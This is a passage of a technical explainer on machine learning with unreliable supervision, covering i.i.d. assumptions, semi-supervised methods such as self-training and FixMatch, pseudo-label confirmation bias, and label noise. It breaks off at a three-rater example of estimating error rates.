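# Learning without reliable answers: semi-supervised learning, imperfect experts, rewards, and data that are not i.i.d.

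## What supervised learning assumes: correct answers and i.i.d. examples

Supervised learning is machine learning from examples that come with answers. Each example pairs an input, such as an email, with a label, such as "spam" or "not spam", and the program looks for a rule that will also label new inputs correctly. Spam filters, readers of handwritten postcodes and many medical image classifiers are built this way.

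Textbook supervised learning assumes that every training example carries the right answer and that the examples are drawn independently from the same source as the new cases. Both assumptions often fail in practice. Some answers are wrong or disputed because people mislabel things and specialists disagree. Examples also aren't always independent. A program that steers a car, for instance, affects its own later inputs.

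### Training error and true error

The standard framework, as described in *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008), starts from an unknown probability distribution $P$ over pairs of an input $x$ and a label $y$. The learner receives $n$ pairs drawn from $P$ and returns a function $f$ that maps inputs to labels. A loss function measures how wrong each prediction is. For categories, this is usually the 0-1 loss, which is 0 when $f(x)$ matches $y$ and 1 otherwise. For numerical predictions, it is often the squared difference between $f(x)$ and $y$.

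The true error of $f$ is its average loss over the whole distribution $P$, and the training error is its average loss over the $n$ training examples. Because $P$ is unknown, we can calculate only the training error, which can be badly misleading. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf give an extreme case. Inputs are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the correct label is −1 below 0.5 and +1 from 0.5 upwards. A program stores every training pair, returns the stored label for any stored input, and returns +1 for every other input. Its training error is zero, but its true error is one half, the same as guessing by coin toss.

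The usual remedy is to hold some examples back from training and measure the error on those. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

### What i.i.d. sampling buys

I.i.d. stands for independent and identically distributed: each example comes from the same distribution, regardless of the others. Suppose a classifier is finished and someone tests it on $n$ fresh i.i.d. examples. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 then limits how far the measured error can stray from the true error:

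$$P(|\text{measured} - \text{true}| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2).$$

If $n = 1{,}000$ and the right-hand side is 0.05, then $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40 / 2000}$, or about 0.043. So if a classifier gets 870 of 1,000 test examples right, its true accuracy lies between 82.7% and 91.3%, with 95% confidence. This holds regardless of how the classifier works, how many inputs are possible or what shape $P$ has.

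Precision is expensive, though. The margin shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many examples, and a margin of one point takes about 18,400. (The textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* gives roughly 15,000, because it bounds the deviation in one direction only.)

The argument uses independence and identical distribution for different purposes. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if the classifier errs on test example $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $S$ be the sum of the $Z_i$.

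1. For any $s > 0$, the chance that $S$ exceeds its expected value by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-st}$ times the expected value of $e^{s(S - E[S])}$. This is Markov's inequality, and it needs neither assumption.
2. The exponential of a sum is a product. Independence allows the expected value of that product to split into a product of $n$ separate expected values.
3. Each $Z_i$ lies between 0 and 1, so each of the $n$ factors is at most $e^{s^2/8}$.
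4. Choosing $s = 4t/n$ and $t = n\varepsilon$ gives $\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$. Deviations in the opposite direction obey the same bound, hence the 2 in front.

The four steps show that the measured error is close to its expected value, without assuming that the examples are identically distributed. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) states the inequality for variables that are independent but differently distributed. The expected value equals the true error if every test example comes from the distribution on which people will use the classifier, which is where the argument uses identical distribution.

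Made-up numbers show how the two failures differ. Suppose the 1,000 test scans come from only 100 patients, with ten nearly identical scans each. The scans are no longer independent, so the test is worth about 100 examples, and the margin grows from 4.3 points to 13.6. Now suppose the scans are independent, but 500 come from a hospital where the classifier is right 95% of the time and 500 from a hospital where it is right 75% of the time. The measured accuracy will be close to 85%, as the inequality implies, but doctors at the second hospital will still get 75%. Testing more patients fixes the first problem. It doesn't fix the second, because more scans from the same mix of hospitals only give a more precise estimate of the 85% average.

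Real data break the assumption in both ways. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf mention drug discovery, where laboratory tests are so costly that chemists hand-pick the compounds they label, and time series, where training examples often come from overlapping stretches of the same record. The University of Washington lecture slides *Deep Learning Generalization* add patients whom doctors test because of their symptoms, and data produced by the learner's own interaction with the world.

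The classifier must also be fixed before anyone looks at the test examples. The program that memorised its training pairs fails this condition on its training set, so its perfect score there was no evidence that it would do well on new examples. Testing 20 classifiers on the same 1,000 examples is fine if all 20 were ready beforehand. The chance of a misleading result is then at most 20 times as large, so the margin must widen to about 5.8 points to cover all of them together. But this guarantee no longer holds if a researcher sees one score and designs the next classifier in response.

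### Ground truth, an expert's answer and an adequate answer

All of these calculations concern agreement with the labels, and the theory barely addresses whether the labels are right. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf allow labels to be partly random, either because annotators make mistakes or because the input does not determine the answer (a height of 1.70 metres does not determine a person's sex). They treat both cases with the same mathematics, although the two are quite different for someone who relies on the classifier.

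Ground truth is the correct answer by the standard that matters for the task, which may differ from the answer an expert, rater or program gave. A label is the answer attached to a training example, whether or not it is correct.

In arithmetic, it is easy to tell a correct answer from an expert's mistake. If an experienced accountant writes that 17 × 24 is 398, anyone can check that it is 408. This is a large part of why training on automatically scored answers has gone furthest in mathematics and code. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code against tests.

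Medical scans are harder to label. Wallert, Beudel and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and reliability of susceptibility map-weighted imaging*, asked four radiologists to read brain scans of 180 patients. The patients' neurologists could not tell whether the symptoms came from a neurodegenerative disease, such as Parkinson's, or from something else, such as a drug's side effect. Leaving aside scans they rated as unclear, the radiologists were right in 73% to 83% of cases. Their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They also tended to make different errors. One caught 98% of the neurodegenerative cases but correctly cleared only 48% of the other patients, while another caught 71% and cleared 88%. A model trained on either radiologist's labels would presumably learn that radiologist's bias as well as their skill.

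"Right" here means agreement with the reference diagnosis, the final one in the patient's record, which drew on a different kind of scan and on how the illness developed. It rests on better evidence than one look at one image, but it is still a judgement, and Wallert and colleagues note that certainty had grown "to varying degrees" by then. The ground truth is what has happened in the patient's brain, which no dataset contains directly. The radiologist's reading and the reference diagnosis are two separate judgements about it.

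Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, doubts that there is always such a fact to find. Gitau's example is counting plasma cells in bone marrow, where a share of at least 10% is one of the criteria for diagnosing a type of blood cancer. Gitau argues that when two specialists disagree about a borderline cell, neither is simply wrong, because they are applying slightly different versions of a standard that nobody has fully written down. If so, 94% accuracy against such labels does not mean 94% agreement with clinical reality. This seems right for categories without sharp boundaries. It applies less well to the Parkinson's case, because nerve cells have either degenerated or not, and later evidence can help show which.

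Common practice hides the difficulty in both cases. Dataset builders often collect several opinions and keep only the majority's. An image that 6 of 10 experts call positive then gets the same label as one that all 10 call positive, as Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) point out in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*. When they scored models against graded labels that kept the disagreement, the models' ranking changed on several tasks, sometimes including first place. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the answers are uncertain enough, an expert may score no better than someone labelling at random.

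The third case is a driver who reaches the office without an accident but brakes late at every light, drifts over the lane markings and follows the car in front too closely. The outcome is adequate, but few of the thousands of steering and braking decisions in a recording of the trip are what a good driver would have done. Nobody has a record of the correct steering angle for each moment either.

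This is different from a task that has several correct answers. Another route to the office might have been equally good, and a mathematical problem can have a vast number of valid solutions that differ only in wording or approach. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) handles both situations with a function that scores each answer to each question between 0 and 1. Several answers can share the top score, and a demonstrator who often gives lower-scoring answers is merely adequate. The goal is for the learner's average score to come within a small margin of the demonstrator's. This is a good goal when the demonstrator is excellent, but a rather low one when the demonstrator is like the driver above.

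### What each kind of supervision gives the learner

Labels and demonstrations are two of several things a learner can receive.

| Supervision | What the learner receives | What stays open | Where it is typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label (17 × 24 = 408) | The correct answer for this input | The answers for other inputs | Supervised learning |
| Noisy label (one radiologist's reading) | An answer that may be wrong | Which labels are wrong | Supervised learning in practice |
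| Demonstration (a recorded drive) | What someone did in each situation | Whether another action was as good or better | Imitation learning |
| Comparison (the better of two summaries) | Which of two outputs a judge prefers | Whether either is any good | Training from human preferences |
| Reward (1 if the code passes its tests) | A number for what the learner did | What it should have done | Reinforcement learning |
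| Nothing (a scan without a diagnosis) | The input alone | The answer | Unsupervised learning |

In semi-supervised learning, a few inputs come with labels and many come without. Unsupervised learning uses only inputs and looks for structure in them, as when a shop groups its customers by what they buy. Comparisons are usually used in reinforcement learning. Developers train a separate reward model on them, and it supplies numerical rewards, which Yang and colleagues stress are only proxies for the intended goal.

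The rows are not strictly ordered from most informative to least. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds of feedback for tasks with several correct answers: the full set of correct answers, one correct answer from a demonstrator, and a yes or no to an answer that the learner proposes. A yes or no can be much more informative than a demonstration. In one of the paper's examples, the possible answers are 1, 2 and 3. Either 1 is always correct, together with 2 or 3 depending on the question, or 2 and 3 are always correct and 1 never is. A learner that proposes 1 once and hears yes or no can answer every later question correctly. If the learner instead sees demonstrations, and the demonstrator never uses 1, it cannot tell which situation it is in, however many demonstrations it sees.

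"Weak supervision" has no row because writers use it in several senses. *Proceedings of the First Workshop on Weakly Supervised Learning (WeaSuL)* (2021) gives a common division, due to Zhou (2018), into incomplete supervision (some examples lack labels), inexact supervision (the labels are too coarse, such as "there is a tumour somewhere in this image") and inaccurate supervision (some labels are wrong). *Detecting Fake News with Weak Social Supervision* (2019) notes that definitions differ and gives another, based on coarser or noisier input from subject experts. Some writers mean semi-supervised learning. A weak *supervisor* is a source of labels that is less capable at the task than the model that learns from it, and it can label every example. A very capable expert who labels only ten examples supplies weak supervision but is not a weak supervisor.

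### Decisions in sequence

A spam filter judges each email separately, but a driver or a chess program makes many decisions in a row, and each one affects the situation it faces next. The situation at a given moment is the state, and what the learner does in it is the action. A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The horizon, written $T$, is the number of decisions in one attempt at the task. A program that adjusts the steering ten times a second on a twenty-minute drive has a horizon of 12,000.

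A language model fits the same description. It writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The state is the user's prompt plus the text the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself, which assigns a probability to every possible next token. A 300-token reply has a horizon of 300, and any reward typically arrives only at the end.

The analyst has some choice about what counts as a single decision. Joshi and colleagues describe the token-by-token view but prefer to treat a whole reply as one action, which makes the horizon 1 and the problem close to ordinary supervised learning. Yang and colleagues also give a single question and answer a horizon of 1, and reserve longer horizons for models that act repeatedly, for example by using software tools and reading the results. Treating a reply as one action is convenient when only the finished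 reply matters, but it leaves out what happens within the reply, such as an early mistake that the model then builds on.

Each policy also has a state distribution, which is how often each state occurs when that policy acts. A beginning driver may often have two wheels on the verge, while a careful driver hardly ever does. The beginner's own steering produces those states, so the data a learner meets while acting are no longer i.i.d. draws from a source fixed in advance.

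## A few labels and many unlabelled examples

A hospital may have 100,000 chest scans but labels for only 500. Supervised learning uses only the 500 labelled scans. Semi-supervised learning also uses the other 99,500, which usually come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The standard theory assumes that the few labels are correct.

### Why inputs without answers might help

With enough i.i.d. inputs, a learner can work out which inputs are common, which are rare and which resemble each other. Semi-supervised learning relies on this information also being relevant to the labels, which in general it isn't. For example, the same pet photographs can be used to train one program to separate dogs from cats and another to separate indoor from outdoor scenes. The inputs are identical in both tasks, so they can't determine on their own which labels are right.

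The argument therefore needs an assumption that ties labels to inputs. Four are common, and they overlap:

- Smoothness: inputs that are close together usually have the same label.
- Clusters: inputs fall into groups, and the members of a group share a label.
- Low density: the boundary between classes runs through a region where inputs are rare.
- Manifold: inputs lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the raw data, and inputs that are close along that surface tend to share a label.

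If the cluster assumption holds exactly, a learner can use the unlabelled inputs to find the groups, and then needs only one correct label per group to identify its class.

### A case without a gap between the clusters

Let each input be a single number. Class A makes up 90% of inputs and follows a bell curve centred on 0. Class B makes up 10% and follows a bell curve centred on 3. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The best boundary is the point where an input is equally likely to belong to either class:

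$$0.9\,e^{-x^2/2} = 0.1\,e^{-(x-3)^2/2}, \quad\text{so}\quad x = \frac{4.5 + \ln 9}{3} \approx 2.23.$$

A classifier with this boundary errs on 3.4% of inputs. A learner that searches the unlabelled inputs for a gap between two clusters won't find one, because the pooled density falls steadily, from 0.073 at 2 to 0.059 at the best boundary, 0.051 at 2.5 and 0.044 at 3, and keeps falling after that. Class B adds only a slight shoulder to the slope of class A. A rule that puts the boundary where inputs are rarest would place it far out in the tail, label almost every input A and err on 10%.

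If the two classes were equally common, the same curves would produce a dip at 1.5, where the best boundary would also be. So how well the low-density rule works depends on the class proportions, which are hard to estimate from a few labels. In the 90/10 case, ten labels include no example of B about 35% of the time.

A learner can handle this example under the stronger assumption that the data come from two bell curves. It can fit both curves to the unlabelled inputs, including the shoulder, and needs labels only to determine which class each curve represents.

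*Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (Ben-David, Lu and Pál, 2008) gives similar examples with equally common classes. Bell curves centred on 0 and 2 merge into one hump, and the best boundary is at its peak, where the data are densest. When one curve is wider than the other, the combined curve can dip in the wrong place. In the paper's example, a boundary at the dip makes about a quarter more errors than the best one, and in an extreme construction it makes twice as many.

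### How many labels can unlabelled data save?

Ben-David, Lu and Pál also asked what a learner can gain without any assumption about the labels. They assumed that the learner knows the input distribution completely, which is more than any real collection of inputs could provide. In their simplest problem, inputs are numbers, and the label is positive up to an unknown threshold and negative above it.

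A learner that doesn't know the input distribution can put its boundary at the largest positive example. It then needs at most $\ln(1/\delta)/\varepsilon$ labels to keep its error below $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. A learner that knows the distribution can choose the boundary that halves the probability between the largest positive and the smallest negative example, and $(\ln(1/\delta) + \ln 2)/(2\varepsilon)$ labels are enough. For an error of 1% and 95% confidence, knowing the distribution lowers the number of labels from 300 to 185. The reduction approaches a factor of two as the required confidence rises, and Ben-David and colleagues prove that no learner can do appreciably better than this, however well it knows the distribution.

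Their proof stretches the crowded parts of the number line and squeezes the empty ones. This turns any smooth distribution into a uniform one, and a threshold remains a threshold. Clusters and gaps therefore don't make the problem easier, as long as the true threshold may lie anywhere. They also found a constant-factor limit for unions of intervals, and conjectured one for every class of rules.

The conjecture was too broad. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi showed in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (2013) that the saving can be arbitrarily large for classes of infinite VC dimension, which can label arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way. For a finite class that includes the two constant rules ("always yes" and "always no"), they showed that the saving is at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of rules. For a million rules, that logarithm is about 14.

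Göpfert, Ben-David and colleagues (2019) proved in *When can unlabeled data improve the learning rate?* that a finite unlabelled sample cannot make an unlearnable problem learnable, although full knowledge of the distribution it is drawn from sometimes can. They also constructed fixed sets of tasks where a finite unlabelled sample makes the error fall faster. In one, the excess error shrinks in proportion to $1/\ell$ instead of $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the number of labels, so cutting it to a tenth takes ten times as many labels rather than a hundred times.

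The most recent work examines when a learner can trust what it infers from unlabelled inputs. Numbers help illustrate an example from *Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026). Suppose there are 10,000 possible inputs, at most 100 have the minority label, and nobody knows which label that is. If all inputs are equally common, a learner can look at one label, predict it everywhere and expect an error of at most about 2%. But if half the probability sits on the 100 minority inputs, this strategy is no better than a coin toss. Repeats among the unlabelled inputs can help distinguish the two cases. A sample of 100 would contain on average about 12 repeated pairs in the uneven case and half a pair in the even one. A sample of five would usually contain none in either case.

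Dughmi and Pour therefore compare learners only with guarantees that unlabelled inputs can certify. They show that a purely supervised learner can match any such guarantee, up to constant factors, if it gets roughly the square of the number of labels, and that no supervised learner can do so with substantially fewer. The sequel, *Relatively Smart II* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026), shows that all the extra data can be unlabelled. Ignoring constants, 100 labels plus 10,000 unlabelled inputs can replace 10,000 labels.

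The saving in labels can be large for particular input distributions, but a general-purpose method may need too much computation to achieve it. Many learning algorithms rely on finding the rule that makes the fewest errors on a given labelled sample. Dughmi and Pour prove that a learner that can access the rules only through this operation must either repeat it an impractical number of times or give up most of the saving. And no amount of unlabelled data can verify an assumption about labels, such as the cluster assumption.

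### Self-training and FixMatch

In practice, people mostly go ahead without a certificate. The oldest method is self-training, which dates from the 1960s:

1. Train a model on the labelled examples.
2. Run it on the unlabelled inputs and record the most probable class for each.
3. Where that class has a probability above a chosen threshold, attach it to the input as a pseudo-label, a label produced by a model and then used to train a model.
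4. Retrain on the real labels and the pseudo-labels together, and go back to step 2.

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, combined pseudo-labels with consistency regularisation, which trains a model to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same input. A single training step of FixMatch goes like this:

1. Take 64 labelled and 448 unlabelled images.
2. Alter each unlabelled image slightly, with a small shift and, half the time, a mirror flip, and compute the model's class probabilities.
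3. If the top probability is at least 0.95, use that class as the pseudo-label. Otherwise skip the image for now.
4. Distort the same image heavily and blank out a patch of it.
5. Adjust the model so that it gives the pseudo-label for the distorted image, while also fitting the labelled images.

In symbols, with $m$ unlabelled images, the loss is

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{labelled}} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}[\max q_i \ge 0.95]\,\bigl(-\ln p_i(\hat y_i)\bigr),$$

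where $q_i$ holds the probabilities for the slightly altered image, $\hat y_i$ is the top class, and $p_i(\hat y_i)$ is the probability of that class for the distorted image. Suppose the model gives "frog" a probability of 0.97 on the slightly altered photo and 0.60 on the distorted one. The photo's loss is $-\ln 0.60$, or about 0.51, and training pushes the 0.60 up. If the first number had been 0.90, the photo would have contributed nothing.

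On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, FixMatch reached 94.9% accuracy with 250 labels, compared with about 50% for plain pseudo-labelling. With four labels per class, FixMatch averaged 88.6%. With one per class, its accuracy depended heavily on which images were labelled. It ranged from 49% to 85% with randomly chosen images, had a median of 78% with very typical ones, and was 10% with outliers, the level expected by chance.

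The heavy distortion was essential. When Sohn and colleagues used slight alterations for both steps, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%.

Like any other method, FixMatch needs an assumption about labels, and it assumes that its alterations don't change them. Whoever chooses the alterations has to know that a shifted or distorted frog is still a frog. Sohn and colleagues flipped the images in every dataset except the one made of house numbers, where a mirrored digit may no longer be a digit. *Fast Rates for Semi-Supervised Learning via Data-Augmentation Graph Regularization* (Oberman, 2026) gives a formula for this dependence in a related method. The method links two images if alterations of a common original are likely to produce both, and favours classifiers that treat linked images alike. Under conditions on how evenly the links divide the data, the expected error on the unlabelled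 images is at most $C/n + R$, where $n$ is the number of labels, $C$ doesn't depend on $n$, and $R$ grows with the weight of the links between images of different classes. Good alterations make $R$ small, so a few labels can be enough for a low error.

### How a wrong pseudo-label reinforces itself

The two bell curves from earlier show the basic problem. Suppose a handful of labels leads the learner to put its boundary at 1 instead of 2.23, and so misclassify 14.5% of inputs. Self-training without a confidence threshold then labels everything above 1 as B and everything below as A, and fits a new boundary to these pseudo-labels. The boundary at 1 already fits them perfectly, so more rounds and more unlabelled inputs change nothing.

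Training on its own pseudo-labels can make a neural network worse. Suppose it gives a photo of a delivery van a 0.96 probability of being a car, which passes the threshold of 0.95. Training then raises the probability of "car" for distorted versions of the photo and for similar images. Other vans that were at 0.93 now pass the threshold and are labelled "car" too. The training loss still falls, because it measures agreement with the pseudo-labels. Researchers call this confirmation bias. The mistakes are shared errors because they all come from one model's rule, so adding more unlabelled vans only repeats them.

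A high threshold helps. In Sohn and colleagues' tests, a low one reduced accuracy by more than 1.5 percentage points, even though it let in more pseudo-labels. But a threshold removes only doubtful answers, so it would not remove a confident mistake like the van. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2025) note in *Language-Assisted Debiasing and Smoothing for Foundation Model-Based Semi-Supervised Learning* that large pretrained models can also favour some classes over others, which skews the pseudo-labels.

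*Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single cut-off with three bands of confidence. Confident pseudo-labels serve as ordinary labels. In the middle band, the model is trained only to match the earlier probabilities, and in the lowest band, training discourages it from committing to its top guess. Each band trains its own small set of added weights, so unreliable pseudo-labels don't affect the weights trained on reliable ones. However, the confidently mislabelled van would still fall in the top band.

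### Removing noise, then forgetting signal

Self-training can copy a model's mistakes, but it can also improve predictions. Wu, Yang and Sun (2026) explain both effects in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, using a setting simple enough to solve exactly. Each model is a linear regression with more features than training examples, and the first learns from noisy labels. In each later round, the previous model labels a fresh batch of inputs, and a new model trains on those pseudo-labels alone.

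Because there are fewer examples than features, each batch covers only some of the directions in which inputs can vary. The new model keeps the part of the old one that lies in those directions and loses the rest. Random noise is spread over all directions, so each round removes a good share of it. The signal shrinks only a little each round if it lies along a direction in which the inputs vary a lot, because nearly every batch covers that direction.

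Let $\tau$ be the ratio of features to examples, minus 1. Let $s$ be the variance of the inputs along the signal's direction, with a variance of 1 in every other direction, and let $r^2$ be the squared length of the true coefficient vector. Each fit, including the first one on the noisy labels, keeps a fraction $k = s/(s+\tau)$ of the signal. After $t$ rounds of self-training, a fraction $k^{t+1}$ is left, and the error from lost signal is

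$$r^2 s\,(1 - k^{t+1})^2.$$

The rest of the error shrinks by a factor of $1+\tau$ per round, apart from a small addition for the randomness of each new batch. Putting $s = 25$, $\tau = 1$, $r^2 = 1$ and a label noise variance of 4 into Wu, Yang and Sun's formulas gives these squared errors:

| Rounds of self-training | Error from lost signal | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
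| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |
| 20 | 7.87 | 0.02 | 7.89 |

Three rounds cut the error by almost three quarters, but twenty rounds nearly double it. If training continued forever, the model would predict zero for every input. Stopping early prevents this, and Wu and colleagues give a way to estimate the best stopping point from the data.

Unlike this setting, FixMatch keeps the real labels in every training step, which should slow the forgetting. The analysis also assumes that the initial errors are random noise. A systematic error along a strong direction would survive by the same mechanism as the signal, so self-training can correct scattered mistakes and still leave the vans mislabelled.

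### When the model is already pretrained

In 2018, Oliver and colleagues re-tested semi-supervised methods under equal conditions and found that training on the labelled examples alone worked better than earlier papers had suggested. They also objected to tuning on large labelled validation sets, which someone short of labels wouldn't have. FixMatch later achieved an error of 11.4% on CIFAR-10 with 40 labels, lower than the 13.1% that the best method in the 2018 comparison had achieved with 4,000.

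Those models started from random weights, whereas image classifiers now usually start from a model already trained on millions of images or more. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, tested whether unlabelled data still help in that case. A simple classifier on top of an unmodified pretrained model already scored 85% to 92% on CIFAR-10, so they chose six harder datasets, covering textures, scenes, satellite images, retinal scans, object counting and distances to vehicles. They used two label budgets for each dataset, which gave 12 settings with between 1 and 80 labels per class.

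Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models, CLIP and DINOv2, meaning that they trained them further on each task. They compared four semi-supervised methods with fine-tuning on the labels alone, and chose the settings of every method with measures that need no labels. When they let training change all of a model's weights, labels alone beat all four methods on average, for both models. They then used LoRA and AdaptFormer, two techniques that leave the pretrained weights fixed and train a small number of added ones. The average accuracies over the 12 settings were:

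| Method | CLIP, LoRA | CLIP, AdaptFormer | DINOv2, LoRA | DINOv2, AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 55.7% | 55.5% | 56.0% | 51.6% |
| FixMatch | 53.7% | 53.7% | 47.6% | 47.7% |
| FlexMatch | 56.2% | 53.9% | 48.6% | 47.8% |
| SoftMatch | 59.7% | 56.3% | 50.2% | 48.5% |
| FineSSL | 53.9% | 51.6% | 49.8% | 46.8% |
| Self-training, one set of pseudo-labels | 54.7% | 56.7% | 52.9% | 52.5% |
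| Pseudo-labels from both techniques | 59.3% | 59.7% | 56.7% | 58.0% |
| Pseudo-labels from both techniques and both models | 60.5% | 61.0% | 61.2% | 61.5% |

On average, all four semi-supervised methods did worse with DINOv2 than using the labels alone. With CLIP, the average results were mixed, and SoftMatch came out ahead. Results also varied widely between tasks. On satellite images with two labels per class, SoftMatch raised CLIP's accuracy with LoRA from 72% to 84%. On vehicle distances with ten labels per class, it lowered DINOv2's accuracy from 72% to 28%. One plausible reason is that forests and harbours form neat clusters in a pretrained model's features while distances don't, though the experiment didn't test this.

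Giving SoftMatch a better starting point didn't help. On three of the tasks where it had done badly, Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned DINOv2 on the labels and then continued with SoftMatch. Accuracy fell each time, for example from 68.4% to 63.5% on textures.

Their remedy, in the last row of the table, is to draw pseudo-labels from models that make different mistakes. They fine-tune CLIP and DINOv2 with both techniques, which gives four models, and each casts one vote per unlabelled image. If three vote "forest" and one votes "meadow", the pseudo-label is 75% forest and 25% meadow. They then train a fresh copy of a pretrained model on these pseudo-labels, in a single round and without a confidence threshold. Counting votes worked better than averaging probabilities, because some models tend to be more confident than others and can dominate an average.

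This had the best average in all four columns, but the comparison slightly favours it because the other methods had only one pretrained model. For DINOv2 with LoRA, combining the two techniques without CLIP gained less than a point over using only the labels, and adding CLIP gained another 4.5 points. We would expect this if the benefit comes from combining sources that make different errors, as it does when people combine several fallible raters.

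Other comparisons broadly agree. *Unlabeled Data or Pre-trained Model* (2025) compared pretrained vision-language models with semi-supervised methods, using the same number of labels for each, and the pretrained models did better in nearly all cases. The exceptions were images with low resolution or without clear semantic structure. But pretraining works partly because of unlabelled data. DINOv2, for example, was pretrained on images without any labels, so fine-tuning it on a few labels still draws on the unlabelled data used in pretraining.

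Unlabelled images from the task itself can still help when labels are very expensive and the final model has to be small. In *Training a Student Expert via Semi-Supervised Foundation Model Distillation*, Taghavi, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to outline every object in a picture, a task where labels must cover each pixel. They adapted large pretrained models to the task by self-training, then used them to train a model about 11 times smaller on a few labelled and many unlabelled images. On street scenes, the small model scored 11.9 points higher in average precision than the original large models and 3.4 points higher than the adapted ones.

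## Labels that are sometimes wrong, and measuring accuracy without an answer key

Semi-supervised learning assumes that its few labels are correct. Often, though, every example has a label but some of the labels are wrong. The harm from these errors depends more on how they arose than on how many there are.

### Three kinds of labelling error

Take a yes/no task, and let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the ground truth for input $x$ is "yes". If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best possible classifier answers "yes" wherever $\eta(x)$ is above one half. Labels can go wrong in three ways:

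- Random flips: every label has the same chance $r$ of being wrong, as when a tired annotator now and then hits the wrong key.
- Class-dependent flips: the chance depends on the true class. Annotators might miss 40% of tumours but never mark a healthy scan as a tumour.
- Input-dependent errors: the chance depends on the input itself. Annotators might call most delivery vans cars and get every other vehicle right.

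A formula from Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, covers all three. Let $\rho_{\text{yes}}$ be the chance that a true "yes" gets the label "no", and $\rho_{\text{no}}$ the chance of the opposite mistake. The probability that $x$ carries the label "yes" is then

$$\tilde\eta(x) = (1-\rho_{\text{yes}})\,\eta(x) + \rho_{\text{no}}\,(1-\eta(x)).$$

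With random flips, both chances equal $r$, and the formula simplifies to

$$\tilde\eta(x) - \tfrac12 = (1-2r)\left(\eta(x) - \tfrac12\right).$$

If $r$ is below one half, $1-2r$ is positive, so "yes" is the more common label exactly for those inputs whose true answer is more likely to be "yes". The best classifier for the noisy labels is therefore also the best one for the true answers. But the signal, meaning the distance between the probability of "yes" and one half, is multiplied by $1-2r$. At $r = 0.3$, an input that is 90% likely to be a "yes" is labeled "yes" only 66% of the time. Because sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, a signal 0.4 times as strong needs about $1/0.4^2 = 6.25$ times as many labels. At $r = 0.45$, it needs 100 times as many.

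This result is about the best possible classifier, so it applies only to a learner flexible enough to represent that classifier. Menon and colleagues mention a 2008 proof by Long and Servedio that random flips can make a common way of training linear classifiers do little better than guessing. The relative harm of the two mistakes matters too. Suppose a screening programme is meant to flag everyone whose chance of disease is above 10%. With $r = 0.2$, these are the people whose noisy probability is above 26%, so the programme can't set its threshold without knowing $r$.

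Class-dependent label flips move the decision boundary even when both kinds of mistake are equally serious. In the tumour example, $\tilde\eta = 0.6\,\eta$, which reaches 0.5 only when $\eta$ is 0.83. A learner that treats the labels as correct will therefore classify patients with an 80% chance of a tumour as tumour-free. Anyone who knows the error rates can easily correct this by lowering the threshold on the noisy probability from 0.5 to 0.3.

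Label errors that depend on the input can be harmless. Menon and colleagues show that the best classifier stays the same if, at every input, the error rate is below one half and equal for both classes. Errors do harm at inputs where the wrong label is more common than the right one. Suppose 5% of vehicle photos show vans, and annotators label 90% of those as cars. Only 4.5% of all labels are wrong, far fewer than in the example with $r = 0.3$, yet the best classifier for these labels calls every van a car. Collecting more labels from the same annotators would not correct this.

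In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) calculated how much of this damage is unavoidable. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of inputs where the noisy labels have too little signal or favour the wrong class. With two classes, no learner that sees only noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below $\varepsilon/2$, however much data it gets. A learner that fits the noisy labels as if they were correct has an excess error of at most $\varepsilon$ plus a term that shrinks with more data. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion. Zhu and colleagues also tested ignoring the noise in practice. They fitted a linear classifier to features from a pretrained model and got the best results to date on CIFAR-N, a set of photographs with real human labelling errors.

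These are worst-case results for a learner with no other information. Several labels per input, or a few trustworthy ones, change the situation.

### Three raters and no answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate the error rates of people who fill in patient records when nobody knows the true entries.

Ana, Ben and Cara answer the same long list of yes/no questions. Half of the true answers are "yes", and each rater is equally accurate on both halves. Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cara 70%, and they err independently. Without an answer key we can't see these figures, but we can count how often two raters agree, which happens when both are right or both are wrong:

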